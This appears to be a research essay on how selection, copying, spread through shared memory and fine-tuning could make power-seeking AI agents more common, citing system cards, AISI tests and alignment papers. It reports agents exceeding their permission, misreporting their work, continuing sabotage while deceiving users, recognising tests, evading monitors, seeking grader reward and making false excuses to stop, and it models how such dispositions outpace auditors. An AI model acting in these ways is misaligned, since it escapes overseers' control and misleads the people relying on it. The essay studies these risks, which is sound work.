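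Astra's and Fable's scores are not quite comparable, because Astra's covers all 122 tasks and Fable's covers 113. The leaderboard left out nine tasks on which a fallback model was used. The exact margin matters little here. These figures show that OpenAI is competing to finish long tasks cheaply, but not that customers reward power-seeking or persistence despite a prohibition.

Price competition may even discourage power-seeking. An agent that collects access it doesn't need uses tokens on something the customer did not ask for, so a rival that does only the task will look cheaper. This pressure is weaker when extra access saves work later, for example when a permanent administrator account lets an agent finish all its later tasks faster.

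Customers also pay for consistency. OpenAI says that, in a test using real spreadsheets and reports, Astra answered 62.5 per cent of the questions correctly on all five independent attempts. If the questions were equally difficult, this would require about 91 per cent accuracy on each attempt. Requiring five correct answers out of five penalises the variation between runs that Hägele and colleagues measured. Commercial pressure therefore works against that kind of incoherence, at least in work where somebody can check the answer. Greater reliability also helps an agent pursue a bad goal.

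OpenAI's advice to developers provides more direct evidence about persistence. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* reports that, when a user's intention is unclear, the model may propose a next step and wait for confirmation. For work that can run unattended, OpenAI suggests instructions that tell the model to make reasonable, reversible assumptions and keep going. The model should stop if the scope changes substantially, it cannot proceed, or the user has to make a decision, and it should check before doing anything irreversible or destructive.

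This advice suggests that OpenAI expects some customers to find the default too hesitant. It also means that part of the selection happens after release, when customers write instructions. A developer can release a cautious model that customers then configure into many persistent agents. However, these instructions also limit persistence in ways that rule out much of what makes it dangerous. An agent that stops when it cannot proceed would have stopped at the impossible tasks that led to this year's break-ins.

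OpenAI also describes a tool that lets the model ask the user a question while it continues any work that does not depend on the answer. Asking permission then delays the work less, so customers lose less by choosing an agent that asks. In the earlier example, the cautious agent might finish 88 tasks instead of 80, which would shrink the persistent agent's advantage from $100 to $20. Only customers who paid for less than 4 per cent of the damage would then benefit from choosing the persistent agent.

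Usage data are harder to interpret. Turns in Claude Code are getting longer, which shows that customers accept agents working alone for longer. The trend doesn't show whether the agents met obstacles, let alone whether customers rewarded them for overcoming them.

### The model that OpenAI did not release

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but said on 28 September that it had shelved the model. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing demanding tasks without human help, and less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", putting in less effort when a task gets difficult. However, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, it sometimes carried on without asking the user's permission, used external tools when this was unsafe, and misreported what it had done.

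Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said, "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Jain said OpenAI has to balance keeping a model within its limits against preventing lazy behaviour when the model meets obstacles.

This is evidence for both sides. The model that was less likely to give up was also more likely to exceed its permission. The selection version predicts this correlation, but one model cannot establish it, and the two changes may have had separate causes. The shelving supports Cowen and Boudry, since a company examined a more capable product, disliked its behaviour and kept it off the market during a commercial race.

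That choice caused only a modest delay, and GPT-6.2 Astra came out 50 days after the announcement. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes a heated contest with Anthropic for business customers and notes that the release came days before Anthropic's stock market debut. OpenAI had also paused training of its most capable systems and resumed it only after cutting off their internet access. That precaution limits what a model can do during training, but it doesn't select for a model that would stay within those limits if it had access.

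The decision also followed a summer of break-ins, when OpenAI was under intense scrutiny. It shows that a developer can select against overstepping when the problem is visible and the public is paying attention. It is weaker evidence about what a developer would do in a year without such incidents or scrutiny, or about a smaller company that could not withstand a 50-day delay.

The replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, was better at finishing tasks but not clearly better behaved. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), quotes the main findings of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model. On most alignment tests, particularly those of agentic work, it performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra. Since it also finished more work, a model can apparently get better at finishing tasks without behaving correspondingly worse. But it was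 more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of its reports, and inaccurate reporting was one of the two problems that had kept GPT-6.1 Astra off the market.

A developer that requires each new model to behave about as well as the last will keep behaviour from getting much worse, but it won't reduce the rate of bad behaviour. Mowshowitz argues that equal scores may even hide worsening behaviour, because newer models face harder challenges and tests become more misleading over time.

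### Selecting by test results

The history of GPT-6 Astra shows how much the choice of test matters. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. OpenAI's September launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 per cent of cases without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, and that GPT-6 Astra did so in none. GPT-6 Astra's true rate could still be slightly above zero, but the fall from 48 per cent is far too large to be chance.

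AISI tested the same two models in its own simulations and found the opposite ranking. It measured how often a model attacked a software supplier outside its assignment. According to *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, a September 2026 article in The Next Web, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

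Both results can be correct. Astra is the more capable attacker, so it may complete attacks that Sol attempts but fails to complete. OpenAI may also have removed the kind of overstepping its test measures and left a related kind in place. Either way, Darwin's point about visible characters applies, because a company can select only on what its tests reveal. A company that used only OpenAI's test to choose between the two models would have chosen the one that did worse in AISI's.

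Selection by tests can also favour dangerous models that recognise the tests, which brings back Christiano's argument. The system card reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer screens 1,000 candidate models, of which 50 would overstep badly in real use, and that half of those 50 recognise tests. The screening catches 90 per cent of the dangerous models that don't recognise tests but only 30 per cent of those that do.

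| | Before screening | After screening |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models that recognise tests | 25 | 17.5 |
| Dangerous models that do not | 25 | 2.5 |
| Safe models | 950 | 950 |

Screening reduces the dangerous share from 5 per cent to about 2 per cent, so it is well worth doing. But seven in eight of the remaining dangerous models recognise tests, compared with half before screening, so a second round of the same tests would catch a smaller share of them. Screening can have this effect even if no customer wants a deceptive model and the developer is trying hard to avoid one.

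Developers can reduce the effect by making tests harder to distinguish from real work. When OpenAI used real conversations in place of artificial tests, GPT-5.2 rarely identified the conversations as tests, but they called for only a single answer. To test an agent that works for hours, a developer would have to reproduce the customer's files, accounts and colleagues well enough that the agent could not tell the difference, without giving it access to anything real.

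## What happens when the most goal-directed system is copied?

Selection continues after a developer releases a model. A company that runs a thousand sales agents can see which one sells the most, copy it and shut down the rest. One exceptional instance could then become a whole workforce, depending on what the company copies.

Copying a model's weights only produces more ordinary instances. The new copies lack the instructions, notes and working context that made one agent unusually goal-directed, so they vary in the same way as the existing instances. To reproduce that agent, the company running it also has to copy this state, which is mostly text and therefore easy to copy.

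In the earlier example of a 200-step plan, about ten instances in a million had instructions that made them unusually persistent, and one or two of those would complete the plan. If the company gives those instructions to all million instances, about 134,000 would complete it. Sharing the instructions also moves part of the variation in the correlation formula from the individual term to the shared one.

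### Copying the best worker

This idea is older than language models. In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson imagines an economy run by "ems", software emulations of particular human brains. Employers can copy a trained em as easily as a file, so he expects copies of a few very productive people to do most of the work.

Carl Shulman argued in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) that copying would also favour loyalty to the group. Somebody could test one saved version of an emulation thoroughly, run many short-lived copies of it, and delete them before their values drifted. Groups of copies that accepted deletion for a shared aim, which Shulman calls superorganisms, would outcompete workers who didn't.

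An em's memories and habits are part of the emulated brain, so copying an em copies whatever made it productive. For AI agents, the comparison works only if the company copies state as well as weights, and only if the agent did well for a lasting reason. If scores follow a normal distribution:

expected advantage of the copies = h × observed advantage of the original

Here h is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences in state; the rest is luck. The best of 1,000 agents will typically score about 3.2 standard deviations above average. Its copies will average 2.9 above if h is 0.9, but only 0.3 above if h is 0.1. Testing each agent many times averages out the luck and raises h, so the companies that measure performance most carefully are the most likely to reproduce an extreme agent.

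### How fast a copied disposition spreads

Suppose that people copy agents in rounds, and that agents with a certain disposition multiply by 1 + s in each round relative to the others. The odds, meaning the number of agents with the disposition divided by the number without it, grow by the same factor:

odds after n rounds = starting odds × (1 + s)^n

The disposition reaches half the population when the odds reach 1. If monitors also remove each round a fraction d of the agents with the disposition, the odds grow only if (1 + s)(1 − d) exceeds 1.

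| Copying advantage per round (s) | Rounds from one in a million to half | Removal per round that stops growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,388 | 1.0% |
| 10% | 145 | 9.1% |
| 100% | 20 | 50% |

Removing the most goal-directed systems more slowly than the rate in the last column only delays their spread. With a 10 per cent advantage, removing 5 per cent of them each round lengthens the spread from 145 rounds to 314.

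How long this takes depends on the length of a round. 145 rounds take 24 years if people copy agents only when a new model comes out, once every two months, but six days if agents hand over to new ones every hour.

Most of the growth happens while the disposition is still rare. With a 10 per cent advantage and no removal, its share is below one in 1,000 after 72 rounds, when a test of 100 instances would have a 9 per cent chance of including one with the disposition. After 100 rounds, its share is 1.4 per cent and the same test would have about a 75 per cent chance. It reaches half the population only 45 rounds later.

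The formula describes smooth growth, but a single instance may leave no successors. If the number of successors varies randomly (following a Poisson distribution) around an average of 1.1, a line that starts with one instance dies out about 82 per cent of the time, compared with about 20 per cent for an average of two. A disposition with a small advantage will therefore usually have to arise several times before one of its lines survives. If it arises 12 times, independently and with an average of 1.1 successors, the chance that at least one line survives is about 90 per cent.

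### Spread that nobody chose

A disposition can spread without people copying the system, when one running instance passes it to others after release. This is called **deployment-time spread**. Alex Mallen argues in Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* (2026) that it is the most plausible way for AI systems to become consistently hostile to their developers in the near future.

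In Mallen's account, a model can be largely benign at release. Then a rare situation, such as an unusually ambitious task, leads one instance to adopt a long-term goal that nobody wanted. Tests miss this because it almost never happens. The instance has a reason to recruit other instances, since extra workers help with nearly any ambitious goal, and it can reach them through shared text, memory and code. An instance that cares only about its current task has less reason to recruit others, so Mallen expects ambitious goals to spread better than modest ones.

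The problem Mallen describes could happen with less capable models than deceptive alignment would require. In deceptive alignment, the more familiar danger, a model hides its aims throughout training and testing, whereas the model in Mallen's account has nothing to hide until after release. His premise that tests can miss serious problems is well supported, since Anthropic says its pre-release audits did not lead it to expect misalignment as severe as its models showed in this year's break-ins.

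Mallen concedes that the whole sequence is "still quite unlikely right now", because current AIs are unreliable, bad at stealth and bad at long-term planning. He expects these obstacles to weaken as models improve. In a longer essay, Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, he writes that an ambitious goal "might only need to arise once". That is true if the first instance spreads its goal efficiently, but if the goal spreads only slightly better than others, most lines of copies that start from a single instance would die out.

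Mallen's real-world example is Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which for a period often called itself "MechaHitler" on the social network X. Mallen thinks this was a chance character trait that spread because Grok could read posts on the internet, including its own. The episode shows that a strange persona can quickly become common in a released system. But Grok's replies also share a model and instructions from xAI, and a change to either could alter them all at once, without the persona spreading from one instance to another. Investigators could distinguish these explanations only by checking whether Grok used the name more often after reading posts that contained it. A long-term plan for power would also presumably be harder to notice than this persona was.

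### Experiments on passing it on

In *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, Das, Tay and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent could pass on an aim through its notes. In the first session, a system prompt gave the agent a harmful or unwanted aim, but the agent lacked the means to act on it. In the second session, an agent with a neutral prompt and an unrelated task had those means and could read the first agent's memory. A run counted as a success if the first agent recorded the aim and the second carried it out.

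Across 20 scenarios and 11 models, 58 per cent of runs succeeded when the first prompt stated the aim, compared with 18 per cent when it described only the agent's values. Some aims survived 100 sessions of unrelated work, and weaker models could pass aims to more capable ones. The effect disappeared when the researchers removed the bad aim from the first prompt.

These rates measure what happens once an agent has a bad aim, not how often agents acquire one. Das and colleagues supplied the aims because, they say, current models do not generally pursue them. Some of the explicit prompts also suggested carrying the aim into later sessions, and even the prompts about values could contain hints. One values prompt described an agent that keeps notes on what an environment permits "because environments like this one recur", so 18 per cent may be too high for an agent without that habit.

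It is also unclear whether the second agent adopts the first one's aim. In one scenario, the first agent notes that a folder is a security risk and should be deleted, and the second deletes it, destroying the team's only copy of its operating instructions. The second agent may have believed the false warning without adopting the first agent's aim. A false belief can do as much damage, but it doesn't give the agent a long-term reason to recruit others, and Mallen's argument depends on agents having such a reason. Also, if a memory store serves only one user or project, an aim recorded there can last a long time without reaching anybody else's agents.

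Agents may also influence one another just by interacting. *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026) tested models with default, benevolent or malicious instructions in games where selfish play benefits the individual but hurts the group. Assessments before and after the games showed that the models with default instructions had become more anti-social. Repeating their instructions often made this shift worse, while reinforcing traits the models already had reduced it. The shift doesn't show that the models adopted their opponents' aims, because a player who has just faced a ruthless opponent has good reason to become warier.

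A third kind of experiment tests whether a model continues wrongdoing already under way. In *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* (2026), Kirk, Souly and colleagues had four Claude models act as research agents inside an AI company. None sabotaged the research unprompted. The researchers then had the models take over tasks in which a separate model had generated the earlier steps and had already begun the sabotage.

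These results fit into a simple formula for spread:

new cases per case = later agents that take over the work × share that continue the sabotage

Sabotage spreads only if this number is above 1. The last column of the table shows how many later agents would have to take over each sabotaged task for it to spread, assuming that every agent that continues the sabotage also passes it on.

| Model | Share that continued the sabotage | Later agents needed for spread |
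|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7% | more than 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4% | more than 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3% | more than 33 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (pre-release) | 0% | – |

When each task passes to a single successor, sabotage therefore dies out quickly. Even with Mythos Preview, it would survive three handovers only about once in 3,000 attempts. The danger is greater where hundreds of agents read the same material, as on the message board that preceded the attack on Hugging Face. But reading a stranger's message is different from inheriting a half-finished task, so those agents could be more or less likely to continue the sabotage than a single successor would be.

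Mythos Preview was also more deceptive than the others. According to UK AISI, when the earlier steps included explicit reasoning about sabotage and Mythos Preview continued it, its statements to users differed from its private reasoning in 65 per cent of cases, compared with 5 to 8 per cent for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The models rarely identified the earlier steps as not their own, so they may have been continuing a role they treated as already theirs.

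All four models could reliably distinguish the scenarios from real use when asked, which makes the low rates less reassuring. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a digest of research papers, notes that the software around the models was hard to distinguish from a real deployment, and concludes that the models can recognize the test from the tasks. If so, making the software more realistic won't prevent this.

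### Would anybody notice?

In its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic argued that somebody would probably notice if a large piece of dangerous information reached hundreds of instances over a few days, because instances communicate mainly through text that automated monitors or employees read. Early attempts would also probably fail in visible ways. Anthropic accepts that detection helps only against attacks that take days or do recoverable damage.

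Anthropic also argues that a model that attacks at all would probably attack more than once. Suppose each of n instances has a good opportunity and attacks independently with probability p. The chance of exactly one attack is highest when p = 1/n, where it is only about 37 per cent for large n. Otherwise there is no attack or more than one, and several attacks give monitors several chances to catch one. If copies tend to make the same choice, a lone attack is even less likely, but the attacks may all come at once, before anyone can act on the first.

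The same risk report gives reasons for doubt. Anthropic's routine monitoring did not cover training or most evaluations, and this year's break-ins happened during evaluations. A METR researcher who attacked the monitors found one strategy that they almost never caught, though Anthropic thought Mythos Preview was unlikely to discover it. In another exercise, Anthropic trained a model to put flaws into code, but only once it had worked through several sessions with the same memory file. An audit like the ones Anthropic performs before release missed this behavior, although monitoring of the model's work caught it. Audits that mostly start with an empty memory are badly suited to finding dispositions that depend on what has built up over earlier sessions.

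Mallen largely agrees with Anthropic about Mythos Preview but points out that the overall risk assessment never refers to this analysis. He found no discussion of deployment-time spread in the safety documents for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1, xAI's Grok 4.1, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 or Meta's Muse Spark.

An imperfect monitor can stop a disposition from becoming more common. In a subset of the memory experiments, Das and colleagues had an AI model audit each note before it entered the agent's memory, which reduced the success rate from 71 to 34 per cent. Removing the memory tool reduced it only to 11 per cent, because agents wrote their aims in ordinary files instead. Das and colleagues consider neither defence sufficient, which is right if a single success would be a disaster. But if an auditor blocked 52 per cent of transmissions in every round, even a disposition that would otherwise double each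 round would slowly become less common.

This works only if the auditor's misses are random. Suppose one case in 100 has wording the auditor can never detect. Those cases keep their full copying advantage while the auditor removes their competitors. With a 10 per cent advantage, they would grow from one in 100 million to half the population in 193 rounds, only 48 more than without an auditor.

### How similar are different models?

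A disposition in one company's model would be less dangerous if other companies' models were unlikely to share it. Nobody has measured how strongly goal-directedness correlates across models, but two studies have measured how often models make the same mistakes.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same answer when both were wrong.

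| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did accurate models, even when their makers differed. For example, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 chose the same wrong option 99.9 per cent of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no announced connection between them. There may therefore be fewer independent models on the market than brands.

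Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models. Their measure corrects for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The measure is 0 for independent models and 1 for models that always agree. The correction is needed because two independent models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will both be right on 81 per cent of questions by chance. Goel and colleagues compared models only with others of similar accuracy from different developers, and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. Applying the same correction to the averages from Kim and colleagues gives 0.34 for HuggingFace and 0.40 for Helm, a smaller gap between the two leaderboards than in the raw percentages.

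Errors in the answer key could explain part of the trend. When the key is wrong, two good models will both choose the correct option and both be marked wrong. If the key is wrong on 5 per cent of questions, a model marked wrong on 10 per cent could have answered half of those correctly, and this share rises as models improve. But errors in the key can't explain why models from the same company agree more than other models of similar accuracy.

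Models can share a misconception about chemistry without sharing a willingness to break rules, so these figures don't estimate ρ, the correlation between instances in goal-directedness. They are more relevant to monitoring. Goel and colleagues found that AI judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after allowing for accuracy. A monitor with the same blind spots as the agent it watches would miss the same cases in every round, and those cases keep growing.

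### Acting together and being corrected together

Copies of one agent, with the same weights and state, will tend to misbehave together. They might even coordinate without communicating, because each can predict what the others will do. This makes Shulman's superorganisms a better model of the danger than a single goal-directed machine.

Identical copies do not necessarily share a goal. Mallen's essay for Redwood Research is about "fitness-seeking" AIs, which want to do well by whatever standard training rewarded, such as a high score on the current task. Each copy cares about its own score, so two copies want different things. Mallen says one would readily report another for a reward. He also thinks a more ambitious instance could recruit them by promising rewards, so their selfishness offers only partial protection.

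Similarity also helps developers. A developer that finds a fault in its model can retrain or withdraw the model, which affects every copy the developer runs. No single correction would fix a million agents that each had a different fault. Central control also carries a risk, because a bad update reaches every copy too.

However, replacing a model's weights does not erase its saved state. In the memory experiments, agents with no bad aims acted on notes that an earlier agent had left, and a replacement model could do the same. Clearing the state without changing the model may not be enough either. OpenAI's agents began exchanging messages again within a day of a reset. A developer would have to replace the model and clear the state, and doing so once may only delay the problem. If a disposition with a 10 per cent advantage has reached half the population and the developer removes 99 per cent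 of the agents that have it, it will return to half the population in about 48 rounds.

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and its developer can publish a corrected version but can't make people install it. UK AISI found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Withdrawing a dangerous closed model therefore may not keep similar abilities out of circulation for long, although an open model with those abilities might not have the same disposition.

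## How does fine-tuning change the extremes?

Fine-tuning can make dangerous instances far more common even if the total number of instances stays the same. Suppose that goal-directedness follows a normal distribution and that instances become dangerous five standard deviations above the mean. About 3 in ten million instances would pass that threshold. If further training raises the mean by one standard deviation, or widens the spread by 25 per cent, the threshold is only four standard deviations above the mean, and about 110 times as many instances pass it. Without that training, it would take about 110 times as many instances to produce the same number of dangerous ones. Like the earlier examples, these figures are illustrative.

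| Change to the distribution | Instances past the threshold, per billion |
|---|---|
| None | 287 |
| Mean up by one standard deviation | 31,700 |
| Spread 25% wider | 31,700 |
| Mean down by one standard deviation | 1 |
| Mean down by one standard deviation and spread 25% wider | 790 |

In the last row, training has made the typical instance less goal-directed, yet dangerous instances are almost three times as common as before.

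Small changes have such large effects here because the normal distribution has a thin tail. Under the Pareto distribution with α = 3, raising the mean or widening the spread by the same amounts increases the share past the threshold by only about 60 per cent, from 5 to 8 in 1,000.

### What training rewards

Developers do much of their fine-tuning by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a grader (often a program that checks the result) scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This shapes the model's behaviour directly, but affects the reasons behind it only indirectly.

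In December 2025, Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed the behavioural selection model, a way to reason about an AI's motives. It starts from patterns in the AI's processing that influence its actions. Training strengthens the patterns that lead to high-scoring actions, and these go on to influence the released system. To predict an AI's motives, one therefore asks which patterns do most to cause their own selection. A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, describes three candidates.

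| Motive | What the AI aims for | Likely behaviour after release |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seeking | Reward, or being selected, for its own sake | Tries to do well by whatever standard seems to apply |
| Scheming | Long-term power, to use for some other goal | Tries to take power from people when it can |
| A kludge | Many narrow aims that happened to earn reward | Repeats what worked, and rarely finds new strategies |

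All three can produce the same behaviour during training, including cheating wherever it is rewarded. A test that resembles training would therefore find the same average for each, although their extremes after release could be very different. A kludge, which is close to what Grace calls a weak pseudo-agent, may cheat constantly without ever discovering that controlling the grading system would be more useful than faking a test result.

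Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (January 2026) gives a reason to expect fitness-seeking more than scheming. Both are single goals that apply in every situation, and training may strengthen patterns that are useful in many situations. But a schemer also has to work out, each time, that scoring well now serves its distant goal. This extra reasoning never changes the schemer's behavior in training, so the reasoning may weaken or never develop. The argument doesn't rule out kludges, and the essay says fitness-seekers are far from certain to arise at all.

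The model also leaves out reflection, an important omission that the follow-up post concedes. An AI might change its aims by reflecting on them, and the post says this could even be the dominant cause of AI motives. If so, knowing what training rewarded would reveal little about the most extreme instances, since those would be the ones whose reflection had taken an unusual course.

How dangerous a fitness-seeker is depends partly on how far ahead its goal extends. *Fitness-Seekers* defines an episode as a set of actions that share a reward. Taking power is very unlikely to help an AI earn a reward that arrives after a few actions, but it could help an AI that treats its whole deployment as one episode. Training a model on week-long tasks might therefore make it more dangerous than training it on ten-minute tasks, even if the longer tasks didn't make it pursue a high score more strongly.

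In some forms of reinforcement learning, developers set this reach with a number, γ, between 0 and 1. Training strengthens each action according to its return:

return = next reward + γ × the reward after that + γ² × the one after that + …

A reward that comes 50 steps later counts for about 0.5 per cent as much as an immediate one when the discount factor γ is 0.9, and about 61 per cent as much when γ is 0.99. Language models usually get a single reward at the end of an episode, which makes the return the same for every action, so the length of the episode matters more than γ for them.

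### Score-seeking

The attack on Hugging Face led some researchers to describe the agents' motive as score-seeking. *Are we existentially threatened by the type of AI*, an essay about the attack, defines this as trying to get a high score from whatever grades the current actions, regardless of instructions, side effects or later consequences. The essay says OpenAI's training had probably never rewarded breaking into another company to cheat on a test. If so, the agents pursued their aim with a strategy that was new to them, which is hard to explain with a kludge. However, training had presumably rewarded plenty of hacking, and the essay also says the test's subject makes it unclear how new the behaviour was.

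To measure score-seeking, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, changed a model's beliefs about its grader and observed whether its behaviour changed to match (*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, 2026). Counting how often a model cheats isn't enough, because it may cheat out of habit. Its written reasoning is also unreliable evidence, since the model may act on a belief about the grader without mentioning it.

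They fine-tuned two copies of the same model on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. In the first copy's documents, graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of writing loops in the programming language Python, while OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary loops. The second copy's documents reverse both preferences. Both copies then write code, and the measure is:

grader gap = share of comprehensions when graders prefer them − share when graders prefer loops

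If the first copy used comprehensions 80 per cent of the time and the second 30 per cent, the gap would be 50 percentage points. A model that followed the leadership's preference would have a negative gap. The two authorities must disagree because a model that learned only what graders like might infer that users like it too, and write comprehensions to be helpful. In other versions of the experiment, the user or a fictional EU regulation replaced the leadership.

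The team applied this to checkpoints (copies saved at successive stages of training) from a run that trained OpenAI's o3 for capability without safety training. The grader gap tended to grow over the run. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as the user and the leadership, the gap stayed small. Reinforcement learning had therefore made the model more responsive to graders in particular rather than to authority in general.

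The effect extended to honesty. In one test, a model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then finds it can't finish the task without it. The late checkpoint's choice to keep or break its promise depended much more on what it believed graders rewarded than the early checkpoint's did. If a model is honest because it expects graders to reward honesty, it may stop being honest when it thinks nobody is grading.

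To check the measure, the team used two open-weight models that Redwood Research had trained to exploit flaws in their tests. The average gap on comprehensions was 86 points for the fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The same kind of fine-tuning changed the gap far less for Kimi K2.5, which is consistent with Redwood's view that this model had absorbed the habit less strongly.

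The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), also reports tests designed to bring out reward-seeking in two checkpoints related to o3. The checkpoints reasoned explicitly about the grader in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts and ended with an action aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 per cent. So in at least 7 per cent of transcripts, a checkpoint took such an action without reasoning explicitly about the grader. In one example from the blog post, a user asks for a random odd number, a stray block of data indicates that a grader rewards even numbers, and the model answers 4.

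These results are good evidence that training can raise the average level of score-seeking. But they come mainly from one training run of an older model, before the safety training that precedes a release, and they don't show how much instances differ. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* points out that the results fit both a model that seeks reward for its own sake and one that seeks it as a means to something else. The second kind would be far more worrying because it includes schemers.

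Some people doubt that models seek reward in any general way. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* argues that a model that always sought reward would be less trustworthy and less ethical than the ones people use every day. A commenter replies that this view is getting worse at predicting new evidence. Both could be right if models seek high scores mainly when they see signs of a grader, because ordinary users would then rarely see this behavior.

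Wanting high scores also doesn't always make an agent persistent. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 making up nonsensical excuses for stopping before finishing a task, though it is hard to tell whether the models believed them. According to Redwood Research, fitness-seekers try to do well only in ways that somebody might check. That would explain why an agent might work for 1,881 actions when the test requires a secret text, which it either has or doesn't, but give up early on a report that only has to look complete. Training that rewards scores may therefore make persistence vary more between situations, as well as raising the average.

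### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow task can also change its behaviour on unrelated ones. In 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues trained a well-behaved model to write insecure code, and it started behaving badly in general, which they called *emergent misalignment*. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* reports that the model suggested a bored user try random expired medications, gave tips for making money that involved theft and violence, and named Hitler as its favourite historical figure. In a follow-up, some of the same researchers trained a model to give the nineteenth-century names of birds, and it began to express nineteenth-century opinions about women.

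The average clearly moved, but these results are single answers, which are compatible with very different tails. Suppose that a fine-tuned model makes a bad choice one time in five. If its choices are independent, an instance will make ten bad choices in a row about once in ten million attempts. If instead one instance in five is bad throughout, perhaps because something in its context led it to adopt a malicious role, ten bad choices in a row will happen in a fifth of attempts. Only the second case resembles a lasting goal. But even there, the expired medications, the theft and the praise of Hitler serve no common objective. They look more like signs of a consistent character than steps in a plan, although a malicious character might adopt a plan if somebody gave it a long task.

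The article also describes such models as easy to change, with a little bad code making them admire Hitler and a little of something else making them good again. This is somewhat reassuring, because an aim that the next few documents can reverse is unlikely to survive a long campaign. But it also means a customer could easily shift a model's average behavior by accident.

In August 2026, Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic tried training that was closer to real agent work. After the attack on Hugging Face, they wanted to know what faulty training tasks do to a model, so they trained a version of Claude on the worst ones they could find. The model, called Hacker Opus, cheated and hacked its way through tests, including a replica of the situation that led to the attack. But outside tests it behaved no worse than ordinary Opus. It refused to help a user with a terrorist plot and refused to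 escape onto the internet when urged to.

Anthropic could, however, get Hacker Opus to do these things by telling it that it would be graded and making a grader clearly visible. Its misbehaviour therefore serves one purpose across many different tasks, which makes it better organised than the insecure-code model's. It also depends on the situation, so a developer who measured only ordinary requests would find no change in the mean, even though the same model behaved much worse whenever a grader was visible.

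Anyone with enough computing power, not just the developer, can fine-tune an open-weight model. Each fine-tuned version is a new draw of M, the part of the correlation formula that all of a model's instances share. This can make extreme instances more common even if fine-tuning has no effect on average. Suppose fine-tuning moves a model's mean up or down at random, with a standard deviation half as large as the one among instances of the same model. If people run every version equally often, instances past the five-deviation threshold become about 13 times as common overall. They are also spread very unevenly across versions. Among 10,000 versions, the highest would typically have a mean about 1.9 standard deviations above the original's, and about one in 1,000 of its instances would be past the threshold.

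Many of the modified models that people have published are conversions to a smaller file size or were never meant to act as agents, so their total number would not be the right N for this calculation. The model being fine-tuned also matters. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports results from Gray Swan, an AI security company, which measured how often models exploited gaps in an evaluation without doing the task. Open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst, so some people who fine-tune open models start from a high average rate of this behavior. Two closed models, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, did even worse, so open weights can't be the whole explanation.

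### Changing an agent through its instructions

A customer can also make an agent more persistent through its instructions, without changing its weights. In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun, which ran on the open-source agent software OpenClaw, submitted code to Matplotlib, a widely used graphing library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it. By Shambaugh's account, the agent then published a blog post that accused him of gatekeeping and attacked his character. The agent's anonymous operator later said that nobody had told the agent to write the post or read the post before it was published. The operator also released the agent's standing instructions, which encouraged it to hold strong opinions and not to back down.

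The agent tried to get past a refusal by damaging the reputation of the maintainer responsible. That is goal-directed, and it is power-seeking in a small way, since the task did not call for putting pressure on a maintainer. The instructions are a plausible cause, but one case can't separate their effect from that of the model, the agent's accumulated notes, or luck. Researchers could test the instructions' effect by giving the same model the same refusal a few hundred times, with and without the lines about not backing down.

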